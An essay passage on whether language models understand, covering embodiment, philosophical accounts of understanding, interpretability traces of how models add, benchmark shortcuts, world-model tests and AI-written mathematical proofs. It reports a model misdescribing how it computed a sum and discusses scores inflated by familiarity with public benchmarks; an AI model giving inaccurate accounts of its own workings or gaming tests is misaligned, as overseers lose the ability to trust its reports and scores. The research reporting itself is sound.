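| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, suggests that learning from images helped GPT-4. On the vision scale, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's at 0.27 and GPT-4's at 0.76. On the scale for the feet and legs, the increase was smaller, from 0.38 to 0.58. In general, the more a scale had to do with vision, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. But the two models also differ in ways that OpenAI has not made public, and Gemini, which had also learned from images, did not reach the human standard on any of the sensory scales.

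These are old models, and a later experiment makes their low scores harder to interpret. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of this kind. Training raised the match between the relations among words in the model's ratings and those in people's ratings from 0.192 to 0.724, where 1 is a perfect match. Training on Dutch ratings raised the figure for English words to 0.577. The training gave the model information about how people rate words, but no new sense.

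A low score on such a test therefore does not show that the model would need a nose or a torso to do better. A model could also score well without knowing what smelling is like, just as a zoologist could learn to predict how loud a moth sounds to a bat without hearing it as a bat does. The model may also have learned something quite narrow. When Wu and colleagues trained it on questions and answers about the senses instead of on ratings, its ratings hardly improved.

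Two other studies suggest that models have information about the senses but often don't use it as people do. *What Do Language Models Hear?* (2024) tested whether a simple conversion could turn six language models' representations of things into audio models' representations of the sounds those things make. The conversion worked better than chance even for kinds of things not used to fit it, so the language models had learned something about how sounds are related. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) replicated two psychology experiments in which people list whatever properties come to mind for an abstract concept. The lists from 21 language models differed greatly and consistently from people's in how they drew on bodily and social experience. Yet the researchers found internal features for such experience in the models whose internals they examined. The gap may therefore come partly from what models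 mention unprompted, and not only from what they represent.

### Does understanding need experience?

Some philosophers would say these ratings miss the point, because a model has never felt anything. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Cheryl Chen, who says that when someone tells us it is raining, we assume they have felt rain on their skin and perhaps been annoyed at forgetting an umbrella. Chen thinks genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world" in a way that ChatGPT is not.

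In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues that a being could think without ever having had senses. He asks us to imagine a "pure thinker" that has no senses and cannot form mental images. It might start by judging that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers holds that if we can conceive of such a being, it is possible unless someone finds a specific reason why it isn't. One possible reason is the view that every concept is partly made of sensory representations. This view is plausible for the concept of red but much less so for two.

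Being able to conceive of something is not very strong evidence that it is possible, but the example does require opponents to explain what seeing or touching contributes to arithmetic. Chalmers accepts that a being without senses would face significant limits on what it could think about. He argues only that language models' lack of senses does not show that they can't think or understand.

A being without senses might still be conscious. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), also by Chalmers, lists thinking hard about a problem as a different kind of experience from seeing red or feeling sad. So the pure thinker is not a counterexample to the view that understanding requires an experience of grasping, rather than an experience of the thing grasped. An experience of grasping is the only kind that understanding the tides could sensibly require, because nobody has felt the Moon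 pull harder on one side of the Earth than on the other.

Chen and colleagues give an example that might support this requirement. You can learn that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but you seem to understand the fact better when someone shows you a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. The improvement may come from the conscious experience of seeing or imagining the two. But it may instead come from having the information in a form that is easier to use, which a system without consciousness could also have. Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt* summarises the philosopher Henk de Regt's view that understanding depends on a person's skills and the context, not on subjective awareness.

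Experience matters more when the thing to be understood is itself an experience. Chen and colleagues quote an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she has no idea yet what love is. The mother means that her daughter has never been in love, not that she misuses the word. Chen and colleagues suggest that even here, experience may cause understanding without being part of it. Perhaps people have to fall in love to build the right internal model of love, but the understanding consists in having that model. If so, a language model could in principle build it in another way, such as from what millions of people have written about love, and researchers could look for it. But if the feeling is part of the understanding, a language model could not gain that understanding from text alone.

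### The bat is in the room

The comparison with bats shows that a language model may have a different kind of grasp from ours. It does not support the claim that models grasp nothing, because the bat does perceive the wall. To support that claim, a critic needs a case of success without any understanding, which Searle tried to provide with the Chinese room.

The comparison may even be too generous to models, because the bat acts in the room. The echo of its call depends on where the walls are at that moment. If someone moves a wall, the next echo is different, and a bat that ignores the difference gets hurt. A bat that keeps flying safely through changing rooms must therefore be sensing what is in them. A model that answers questions about a room from text alone has only what someone else noticed and wrote down. Its right answers are weaker evidence that it grasps the room than the bat's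 safe flight is, and anyone who claims that it does needs further support, such as the interventions on the Othello network.

In another respect, a model may be closer to us than a bat is. It has learned from human writing, so it may have picked up distinctions that no bat makes, such as that between a load-bearing wall and a partition. Xu's results fit this idea, since the models matched people most closely on the scales not directly about the senses or movement.

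The comparison also fits poorly with tasks that don't depend on a particular sense. If a person and a model both add two numbers correctly, a difference in senses cannot explain any difference in how they understand addition. The network that adds by rotating around circles is a better example here because its method differs from ours.

Some AI systems learn from more than text. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes models that learn from electronic noses and from touch sensors that record how a surface deforms. These sensors divide up the world differently from our senses, so a robot that used them would be much more like a bat than a chatbot is. The University of Cincinnati's *How do bats tell insects from leaves?* (2026) describes a sonar robot with two microphones that finds plastic dragonflies on plastic leaves, because an insect and a flat leaf return different echoes. The robot acts in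 its surroundings and gets fresh information from them, as a bat does, but few people would say that it understands dragonflies.

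## Must understanding resemble human understanding?

A language model's way of grasping a subject might differ from ours as much as a bat's way of finding a wall does. Some people would say that this couldn't be understanding, because they think understanding must be humanlike. "Humanlike" has several meanings, and people who use the word in this debate often don't say which one they intend.

### Results, process and role

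Suppose a child wants two toys that cost 36p and 59p. To find the total, she adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, forgets to carry the 1, and ends up with 85p. A program that has stored thousands of children's answers could make the same mistake, so its results would be humanlike even though it does no adding. A second program could add and carry as schools teach but never forget a step, so it would share the child's process but not her errors. Neither program wants the toys or has to decide which one to put back, so the sum has a role in the child's life that it doesn't have for them.

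Humanlike results are weak evidence of the other two likenesses. Li, Yao and colleagues, in *The Other Mind*, asked twelve language models to rate how similar two years are, for every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. People tend to notice a fixed difference less as the quantities get larger, a regularity called the Weber-Fechner law. The larger models' ratings followed a similar pattern, centred roughly on the present. In most of the models, the best predictor of how far apart the years i and j seemed, when both fell on the same side of 2025, was

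|log |2025 − i| − log |2025 − j||.

With natural logarithms, this puts 1925 and 1935 about 0.105 apart but 1525 and 1535 only about 0.020 apart. The pattern looks human, but Li and colleagues found that separate networks, which only convert text into lists of numbers, also space the years unevenly. The pattern may therefore come largely from how people write about the past and the future, so it doesn't show that the models have a sense of living in the present.

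Few accounts of understanding require any of these likenesses. Moore's does, because it requires a listener's representation to be similar to the speaker's. Most of the others don't require an explanation to matter to whoever grasps it, so anyone who requires a humanlike role has to argue for it separately, perhaps by claiming that nobody can understand a danger without having something to lose.

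### Compact causal concepts

Mitchell and Krakauer base their idea of humanlike understanding on process. They think it depends on concepts, which are internal mental models of things, situations, events and oneself. These mental models are compact and causal, like Newton's account of the planets. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a language model as encoding a vast number of statistical correlations between pieces of text instead.

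They argued that concepts let people make reliable predictions and analogies, reason about new combinations and about what would have happened otherwise, test hypotheses by intervening in the world, and explain what they understand to others. They wrote that AI systems lacked these abilities, apart from "limited sparks" in the largest models.

Much of that verdict is out of date. Models soon matched average human scores on the letter puzzles that test analogy, at least with the usual alphabet. Models also combine facts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, activity representing Texas appeared before the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced that activity with the activity for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A model that can run code can also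 test a guess about a program by changing a line and checking the result. The complaint about reliability is less dated, because models still succeed and fail in ways that surprise people.

None of this settles whether the abilities come from compact causal concepts. Mitchell and Krakauer allowed for other sources in the three questions that they thought the debate should answer:

- Is it a category error to talk about understanding here, because models connect pieces of text only with one another and not with physical, social or mental experience?
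- Do models nevertheless form something like human concepts, and do larger models form better ones?
- If they don't, could their correlations still produce abilities equivalent to human understanding, or even abilities that people cannot have?

Researchers can't answer the first question with better test scores, because it depends on whether understanding requires experience or contact with the world. They can investigate the second by probing and intervention. If the answer to the third is yes, a system can do what people do by understanding without using a humanlike process. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call the correlations such a system relies on "spurious".

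They suggest that AI may already have produced new kinds of understanding, as in AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They expected large statistical models to do best where people have recorded a lot of knowledge, and humans to do best where knowledge is limited and causes are clear. Advanced mathematics doesn't fit this division well. Models are now very good at it, even though a new problem may have no recorded answer and every step has to follow exactly.

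On an ability-based account, "new mode of understanding" is a fair description of systems that predict better than humans can. Whether it is fair on a model-based account depends on what those systems represent, which their predictions alone don't show.

### Instrumental knowledge

In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities, without claiming that the models are like us. They contrast it with the "worldly" knowledge that people ordinarily have, and ask how far instrumental knowledge might include the structured world models that cognitive scientists attribute to people.

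If a model can adapt any recipe, it can tell someone with no buttermilk to add lemon juice to ordinary milk. This ability gives it instrumental knowledge of the substitution. A good cook also knows that the acid in buttermilk reacts with baking soda to make the bubbles that raise the cake. The model might have nothing like this inside it and rely entirely on which ingredients appear together in recipes.

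The model might also represent how acidic an ingredient is. If researchers found a state that did this, and editing it changed the substitutes the model suggested, its ability to suggest substitutes would depend on a small piece of a world model. Anyone who says that models have only instrumental knowledge is assuming that they contain nothing of this kind, and a critic would attack that assumption first. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes the disagreement as between "world models" and "brittle, heuristic shortcuts". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, asserts that a network trained to predict text well is learning a world model, but other prominent researchers strongly disagree.

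The Othello network and the experiment with Texas and California are both evidence against the claim that language models have no world models. But neither shows that a model has a world model of cooking, and a single model may well have one for some subjects and not for others. The idea of instrumental knowledge is useful because we can attribute such knowledge to a model before we know whether it has a world model of the subject. To claim that the model has only instrumental knowledge, we need evidence about that particular subject.

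### Comparing machines with idealised people

People who hold machines to a human standard can be wrong about humans. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) describes a bias he calls "anthropofabulation", which combines a human-centred definition of a mental capacity with an exaggerated view of how well humans exercise it. In some studies comparing children with chimpanzees, the children sat on the lap of someone they knew, while the chimpanzees were tested with strangers on the other side of Plexiglas. Researchers who think human intelligence doesn't depend on its surroundings are likely to overlook such a difference.

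Buckner finds the same bias in the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. We might count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as one example. But human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so the infant receives

10 × 60 × 10 = 6,000

views of the toy, or 7,200 at the higher rate. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, and Buckner suggests that tens of thousands of examples would be a fairer count. That may be too generous, because views a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical and can't teach the infant much that is new. Still, "one" is plainly too low.

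Millière and Rathkopf also describe two biases in how people judge language models. The first, "auxiliary oversight", is the assumption that a model which fails a test must lack the competence the test is supposed to measure. One study found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences.

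Researchers have made similar mistakes about animals. According to the magazine Asterisk, gibbons seemed unable to use tools when experimenters laid the tools on the ground. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are good for swinging but bad for picking things up from a flat surface. When the experimenters hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily.

A model may also fail because it can't do enough computation before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe a network that can repeat its internal processing more or fewer times before answering. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who was making lamps from glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ "were too big". After a few repetitions the network favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

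A defender could abuse this idea by blaming every failure on something auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf therefore ask whether the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role in its successes. Answering that usually requires looking inside the model, so someone who has only the model's scores can't use this test to excuse its failures.

The second bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", leads people to dismiss a successful method because humans don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf hold that a network that adds by an unfamiliar method, such as rotating around a circle, is competent as long as the method is general and flexible.

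### Reasons to keep a human standard

One can reply that we learned the word "understanding" from human cases. When you hear that a colleague understands a contract, you expect her to notice a missing clause, remember the terms next week, and ask about anything that puzzles her. According to Asterisk, the researchers Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina warn that psychological words can mislead by encouraging inferences that hold for human minds but not for AI systems. A model could explain every clause of the contract but have no record of it in the next conversation.

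That is a good reason to state which inferences we intend, but it doesn't restrict the word to humans. People once thought that only humans used tools. In 1960, Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees fishing for termites with sticks. Her mentor Louis Leakey told her that, if she was right, scientists would by definition have to accept chimpanzees as human, but they changed the definition instead.

Millière and Rathkopf accept that research on models has to begin with human capacities, since those are the ones we know, but they deny that a model must share every feature of the human case. If having neurons were part of the definition of a competence, no silicon computer could have that competence, and no experiment would be relevant. But this argument mainly concerns what a system is made of. Someone could require a humanlike procedure without requiring a brain, and experiments could then show whether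 a model meets that requirement. We would still need a reason to impose it.

A better reason is trust. Mitchell and Krakauer point out that how machines understand the world affects how far we can trust them to drive cars, diagnose diseases or teach children. We let people drive alone after a short test because we know roughly what else someone who passes can do and when drivers are likely to fail, such as when they are tired or looking at their phones. We know much less about what else a language model that passes a test can do, or when it is likely to fail. Beckmann and Queloz argue that models, unlike us, run many different kinds of mechanism in parallel, so a sound method and a crude rule of thumb may both contribute to an answer. Li and colleagues warn that models could develop "alien cognitive frameworks" that people can't predict by intuition.

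But this is an argument for predictability, and a system can be predictable without being like us. A pilot can learn when an autopilot will disconnect even though it doesn't fly the way a pilot does. Human errors can also be hard to foresee, as when an honest and confident witness identifies the wrong person. The need for trust is therefore a reason to study where a model fails and to be cautious until we know, but it doesn't imply that a model with an unfamiliar method fails to understand.

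### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can compare a model's process with ours most directly on a task where they know both. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer immediately. They found two main parallel routes through the network.

One route estimates the total. Activity representing a number near 36 plus a number near 60 leads to activity representing a sum near 92. The other route computes the last digit. One state represents a first number ending in 6, another represents a second number ending in 9, and together they produce a state representing a sum ending in 5. The network then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

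This method is sound. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so the one nearest the estimate is the true total whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, and here it is off by 3.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method that children learn at school:

| Step | The method the model described | What the researchers traced |
|---|---|---|
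| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 | "Ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to "ends in 5" |
| Carrying | Carry the 1 | No such step |
| The rest | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | About 36 plus about 60 is about 92 |
| Answer | 95 | The number near 92 that ends in 5 |

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to add without such a guide. Its answer correctly explains why 36 + 59 = 95 but misreports how the network computed the sum. The answer is therefore evidence that the model can explain addition, but not a reliable guide to how it adds. People's accounts of their own reasoning are not wholly reliable either. Buckner cites a large body of psychological research that casts doubt on the idea that we can directly observe our own reasons.

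The process also partly resembles how people add. Many people know the sums of single digits by heart, and many can estimate a total. The network's method is unusual because it does both at once and never carries.

The researchers found the same last-digit states active in quite different texts. In one, the model had to predict the year of publication for volume 36 of a journal. Since 1959 + 36 = 1995, the year should end in 5. When the researchers replaced the activity for "6 plus 9" with the activity for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the model used that state to work out the last digit.

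The tracing method has limits. *Circuit Tracing* explains that researchers follow the steps in a "replacement model", which replaces some of the original model's parts with ones that are easier to interpret. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts, and that some of what researchers see may be an artifact of the tools. The change from 1995 to 1998 is good evidence for the last-digit route, but there could be other routes that nobody has traced.

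Work on other models describes addition differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, and proposed that the models add by rotating it. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a set of circles inside Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. Each circle gives the remainder after division by a particular number. For 36 + 59, the results would be:

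- 0 + 1 = 1 on the circle for 2;
- 1 + 4 = 5, which is 0 on the circle for 5;
- 6 + 9 = 15, which is 5 on the circle for 10;
- 36 + 59 = 95 on the circle for 100.

The largest circle could give the answer alone, but Goodfire thinks it is too imprecise to distinguish neighbouring numbers well. If so, the circles may be more like Anthropic's two routes than they look, since the circle for 10 supplies the last digit and the circle for 100 supplies a rough total.

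Llama uses the same circles for dates. When asked which month comes six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. Some people would do the same, while others would count through the months. To confirm that the model uses the circles, the researchers steered them, and this changed the month it answered, but they had to raise the circles' activity to many times its usual strength.

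### Do different models arrive at the same representations?

Four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed in 2024 that capable models are converging on a shared representation of the world behind their data, according to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things, with pictures and sentences as the shadows. If models differed from us in every respect, they might be expected to differ from one another too, rather than converge.

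Researchers compare two networks by the patterns of similarity within each, because they can't compare them neuron by neuron. The tenth neuron in one has nothing to do with the tenth in the other. For example, they give each network the words "dog", "cat" and "jellyfish" and measure how close together its representations of them are. If "dog" is near "cat" and far from "jellyfish" in both networks, their representations match to that extent, even though their activations have no numbers in common.

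Minyoung Huh, one of the four, applied this method to five vision models and eleven language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models their captions. The more powerful the models were, the more closely their patterns of similarity matched. A match between a vision model and a language model is more informative than a match between two language models, which might reflect only the quirks of similar training text.

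Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who advised three of the four researchers, thinks they are wrong. He argues that a caption and its picture contain much the same information by design, but much of what we see is hard to put into words. He points out that people go to art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. Christopher Wolfram of the University of Chicago notes that a result from one set of data may not hold for more unusual data. Researchers also have to choose which layers to compare and how to measure similarity, which can change the result. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, admits that the question is far from settled but thinks that finding what models have in common explains more than listing their differences.

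Even if the hypothesis is right, models may not understand as people do. Two systems can arrange animals in the same way but use the arrangement differently, just as a child who adds by carrying and a network that adds by estimating can both treat 95 as one less than 96. The agreement may also come more from people's choices than from the world. Photographers chose what to put in those pictures and writers chose what to mention in the captions, so both kinds of model learned from what humans had already selected. A harder test would use models trained on data that people did less to select, such as readings from scientific instruments.

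## Can understanding in a language model be tested?

Suppose a school gives a language model the same geography exam as its pupils, and the model answers every question about tides correctly. The conclusion the school can draw depends on which account of understanding it accepts.

On an ability-based account, understanding is the ability that a test samples, so a broad enough test measures understanding itself, much as a driving test measures driving. An examiner who sets 40 questions still has to generalise to the thousands that could have been asked, but more varied questions reduce that problem. On a model-based account, understanding depends on what is inside the system, and even full marks on every possible question would only be evidence of that.

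If understanding requires a particular causal history, a model's answers can't show whether it meets that requirement. The imaginary AI therapist would give the same answers whichever Alex it had met. Someone would have to check the training records to see where the model got its information. A few developers publish their training text, but for most commercial models only the company can check.

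There is no accepted test of experience. Asking the model is not much use, because it learned to write from people who have experiences, and developers train it in how to describe itself.

### Shortcuts

A benchmark may measure a different ability from the one in its title. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, examined the test on which BERT came so close to people. It scored 77 percent, three points below the average for people without training. Each question gave a claim, a reason and two assumptions, and the system had to choose the assumption that connected the reason to the claim. Here is an invented example:

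- Claim: The town should build a bridge.
- Reason: The ferry is slow.
- Assumption A: Passengers mind the delay.
- Assumption B: Passengers do not mind the delay.

A is the right choice, but B is better if the claim becomes "The town should not build a bridge". In the original test, words such as "not" helped give away the answers, so Niven and Kao balanced these cues between right and wrong answers. The accuracy of every model they tried then fell to chance level.

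BERT's ability to spot cue words is far too narrow to count as understanding arguments, so the case is not a problem for an ability-based account of understanding. The remedy of pairing opposite questions is harder to apply in other subjects, because few have questions that pair so neatly.

Current models still seem to get some help from familiar tests. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare an AI trained towards a benchmark to a high school student taught to the SAT. The company Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training and test data, extended a public benchmark of professional tasks with new tasks of its own. The models' scores, in percent, were:

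| Model | Public benchmark | Mercor's extended version | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6 | 65.3 | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0 | 61.8 | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5 | 58.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2 | 57.8 | 27.4 |

Fable 5 came last on the public tasks but first on the new ones. If the new tasks were only harder, we would expect it to stay last, so the change suggests that the other four models had gained more from familiarity with the public tasks. But the new tasks may also require somewhat different skills. No model's score collapsed as BERT's did. Familiarity may inflate the scores of 2026 models, but they keep most of their score on tasks they are less likely to have seen.

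### Changing the problem

A tester can also take a familiar problem and change a rule that affects the answer. In base nine, for example, the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine. To add 36 and 57 in base nine, you add 6 and 7 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four, so you write 4 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 makes nine, which you write as 10, so the answer is 104. A system that had only memorised ordinary sums would give 93.

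Someone who gets a base-nine sum wrong may still understand addition. The letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet had the same problem, because they required counting positions as well as seeing the analogy. A careful tester would first ask the model to count to twenty in base nine. If it can't, its failure at the sum is weak evidence about how it adds. The tester should also give people the altered problem. Most adults would be slower in base nine and make more mistakes, so the model's loss of accuracy matters only if it is much larger than theirs.

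The best recent results come from entirely new problems. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and how the world responds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, adds that Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels.

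A memorised answer is of little use in such a game, so the claim that models can handle only problems like those in their training text is no longer credible. The result does not show that Astra could handle every altered problem. Someone who learns new games quickly may still be lost when one fact about a familiar subject changes, such as the direction of the Moon's orbit.

### Defining a concept and using it

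*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) describes a failure in which a model explains a concept correctly but misapplies it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme. The name refers to Grigory Potemkin, a minister of Catherine the Great who is supposed to have put up fake villages to impress her as she passed.

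Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a teacher can test whether a pupil understands a concept with a few well-chosen questions because pupils misunderstand it in a limited number of ways. They call such a set of questions a keystone. If a model can misunderstand the concept in ways that no pupil does, it may answer every keystone question correctly and still lack the concept. An exam designed for people would then be a poor test of the model.

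They tested seven models on 32 concepts, with the definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. They then had to classify examples, produce their own, and edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The potemkin rate is

P(wrong use | correct definition),

the share of these further questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. Rates were high for every model and in every domain.

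On Hills's account this is a plain failure, because a person with cognitive control can apply an explanation as well as state it. It is also the fault of the student who recites Newton's law. But how bad it looks depends on how much we demand. In a further analysis, Mancoridis and colleagues required some correct classifications as well as the definition, and then counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten more questions about its use. Suppose a model is right nine times in ten and its mistakes are independent. It will get all ten right with probability

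0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

so it would "understand" about a third of the concepts. At 99 percent accuracy, the figure would be 90 percent. People slip too, and a fair reading of any such score needs theirs for comparison.

GPT-4o and its contemporaries are now several generations old, so their potemkin rates can't be applied to Fable 5.2 or Astra. Only repeating the test could show how often current models misuse concepts they can define. The point about exams is less dated, because it depends on whether models make the same kinds of mistakes as people, not how often they make them.

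### Good directions from an impossible map

The taxi-route experiment mentioned earlier shows that a system can do one task almost perfectly with a map that makes no sense. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan. The networks could nearly always produce a legal route between a starting point and a destination that they had not seen paired in training.

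The researchers wanted to know whether the networks had a coherent map. If two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and face the same way, they can take exactly the same routes from there, so a network with a coherent map will accept the same directions for both. If it accepts "left, then second right" for one taxi but rejects it for the other, it is treating the corner as two different places.

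The researchers measured how often a network treated two such approaches alike, and the result depended on how far ahead they looked. A network trained on random drives scored 100 percent when they compared only the next turn, but 50 percent when they compared longer continuations. Most ordinary tests of a text predictor check one step at a time, so they would not have revealed the problem.

They also forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with other legal ones. When they replaced only one turn in a hundred, the network trained on shortest routes completed about two thirds of its trips, down from nearly all.

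Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the Othello networks. The one trained on synthetic games recovered the true board and played almost perfectly no matter which legal moves the researchers forced on it. The one trained on championship games failed immediately. Beckmann and Queloz read the championship network's attention to distant squares as a sign that it treats the board as a connected whole. Its failure on forced moves suggests instead that it had learned what experts tend to do, which didn't help it after an unexpected move.

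These tests examine only what a network does, so a network might hold a good map and fail to use it, like the models that read about the hidden grid. But on any account of understanding that requires use, a map counts for little if the network can't use it when a road is closed. Comparison with people raises a harder problem, because a commuter may drive one route faultlessly for years and get lost at the first diversion. Most of us would say that the commuter knows the way to work but not the city, and the same distinction suits the network.

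Detour tests are useful on both ability-based and model-based accounts of understanding. A detour is another question to put to the language model, so someone who holds an ability-based account can use it without looking inside the network. For someone who holds a model-based account, the answer is good evidence about the language model's internal map.

These small networks were trained only on routes, while a current chatbot is trained on a lot of text about Manhattan and can run a route-finding program. Astra's success in unfamiliar games makes it unlikely that all current models fail badly after a detour. But the taxi network showed that a model can score well without a coherent map, and it is still unknown how coherent the maps of the 2026 models are.

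### Proofs that nobody had written

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and each solution took about three hours of computing on average. The papers fall into 372 groups of results, roughly 9 percent of the problems tried.

One result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods do. Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her messages from that night, which describe "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction unlike those specialists had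 been using.

A model can't retrieve a proof that nobody has written. *Slopocalypse*, a sceptical blog post about the release, raises the possibility that the model found unpublished work. That is possible in principle, but mathematicians would need to have had hundreds of major proofs they hadn't published. The Unitary Synthesis Problem, which Aaronson helped to pose in 2007, asks whether a quantum computer with the right source of classical information could efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits. Most experts had expected that it couldn't, but the model proved that it could, so it wasn't simply repeating what experts believed.

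Blind search is no better as an explanation. If a proof takes 100 steps and each step has ten plausible choices, there are 10¹⁰⁰ candidate proofs, too many for any computer to try. Something in the model must guide it towards promising steps.

Many of the results come with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A small core called the kernel goes through the argument step by step and rejects any gap. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains what to ask before trusting AI-written Lean code. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* gives the questions as follows:

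- Is the statement the right one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a fault in Lean?

The third question matters in practice. About 45 percent of the October papers came with some Lean code. Buzzard, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), counts 290 theorems with code and notes that for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For instance, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. It has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

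The theorem is proved if the first three answers are yes and the last is no. Lean doesn't understand any of this. Xataka compares Lean's kernel to an auditor who can confirm that a company's accounts add up without knowing what the company does.

The proofs settle whether the mathematics is correct, and they are strong evidence against the idea that models merely retrieve. How much they show about understanding depends on the other abilities that come with understanding a proof. Avigad's list of these includes picking out the key step and explaining why a construction was natural to try. The Unique Games paper did badly on these. Moshkovitz found much of it unclear, with irrelevant citations and earlier results used without explaining why they apply despite known obstacles. But the paper also proves the conjecture's main consequences directly, without going through the conjecture, as one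 might expect from an author that sees how the results connect.

Moshkovitz also asked Astra, the public model, to state what one part of the construction achieves. Astra did so by combining claims scattered through the paper. This is modest evidence that Astra can follow and restate an argument that baffled an expert reader, but a different model wrote the proof, and this test doesn't show whether that model understood it.

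Bad writing is weak evidence against understanding, since many good mathematicians write badly. A tester could learn more by asking the author which step would fail without a given assumption, and why it didn't use the simpler code. Moshkovitz suspects that a more natural proof exists, and an author that understood its own proof well should be able to say something useful about whether one does.

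The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November raises the same problem on a larger scale. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson's (2026) ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with the company's models, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after the announcement, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did."

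Tao was talking about what people had learned, not what the model understands. The proof's length may be more relevant if understanding is compression. By the time of Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, one version had 300,000 lines and a heavily compressed one had 76,000, about 230 times shorter than the original. But the original's length may not show poor understanding, because code written for a checker may spell out a great deal that its author represents compactly, just as a contract is longer than the deal it records. Defector adds that some leading mathematicians are beginning to understand the proof, so it did contain an idea.

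On a model-based account of understanding, the decisive evidence would come from inside the language model, and the proofs alone do not provide it. The proofs also have no bearing on whether the language model experiences anything.

### The same generation of models at work

Mathematics suits a machine unusually well because a checker can determine whether each attempt succeeded. Epoch AI, a research group studying AI progress, instead tested models on its own everyday work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In October, Hong and colleagues reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

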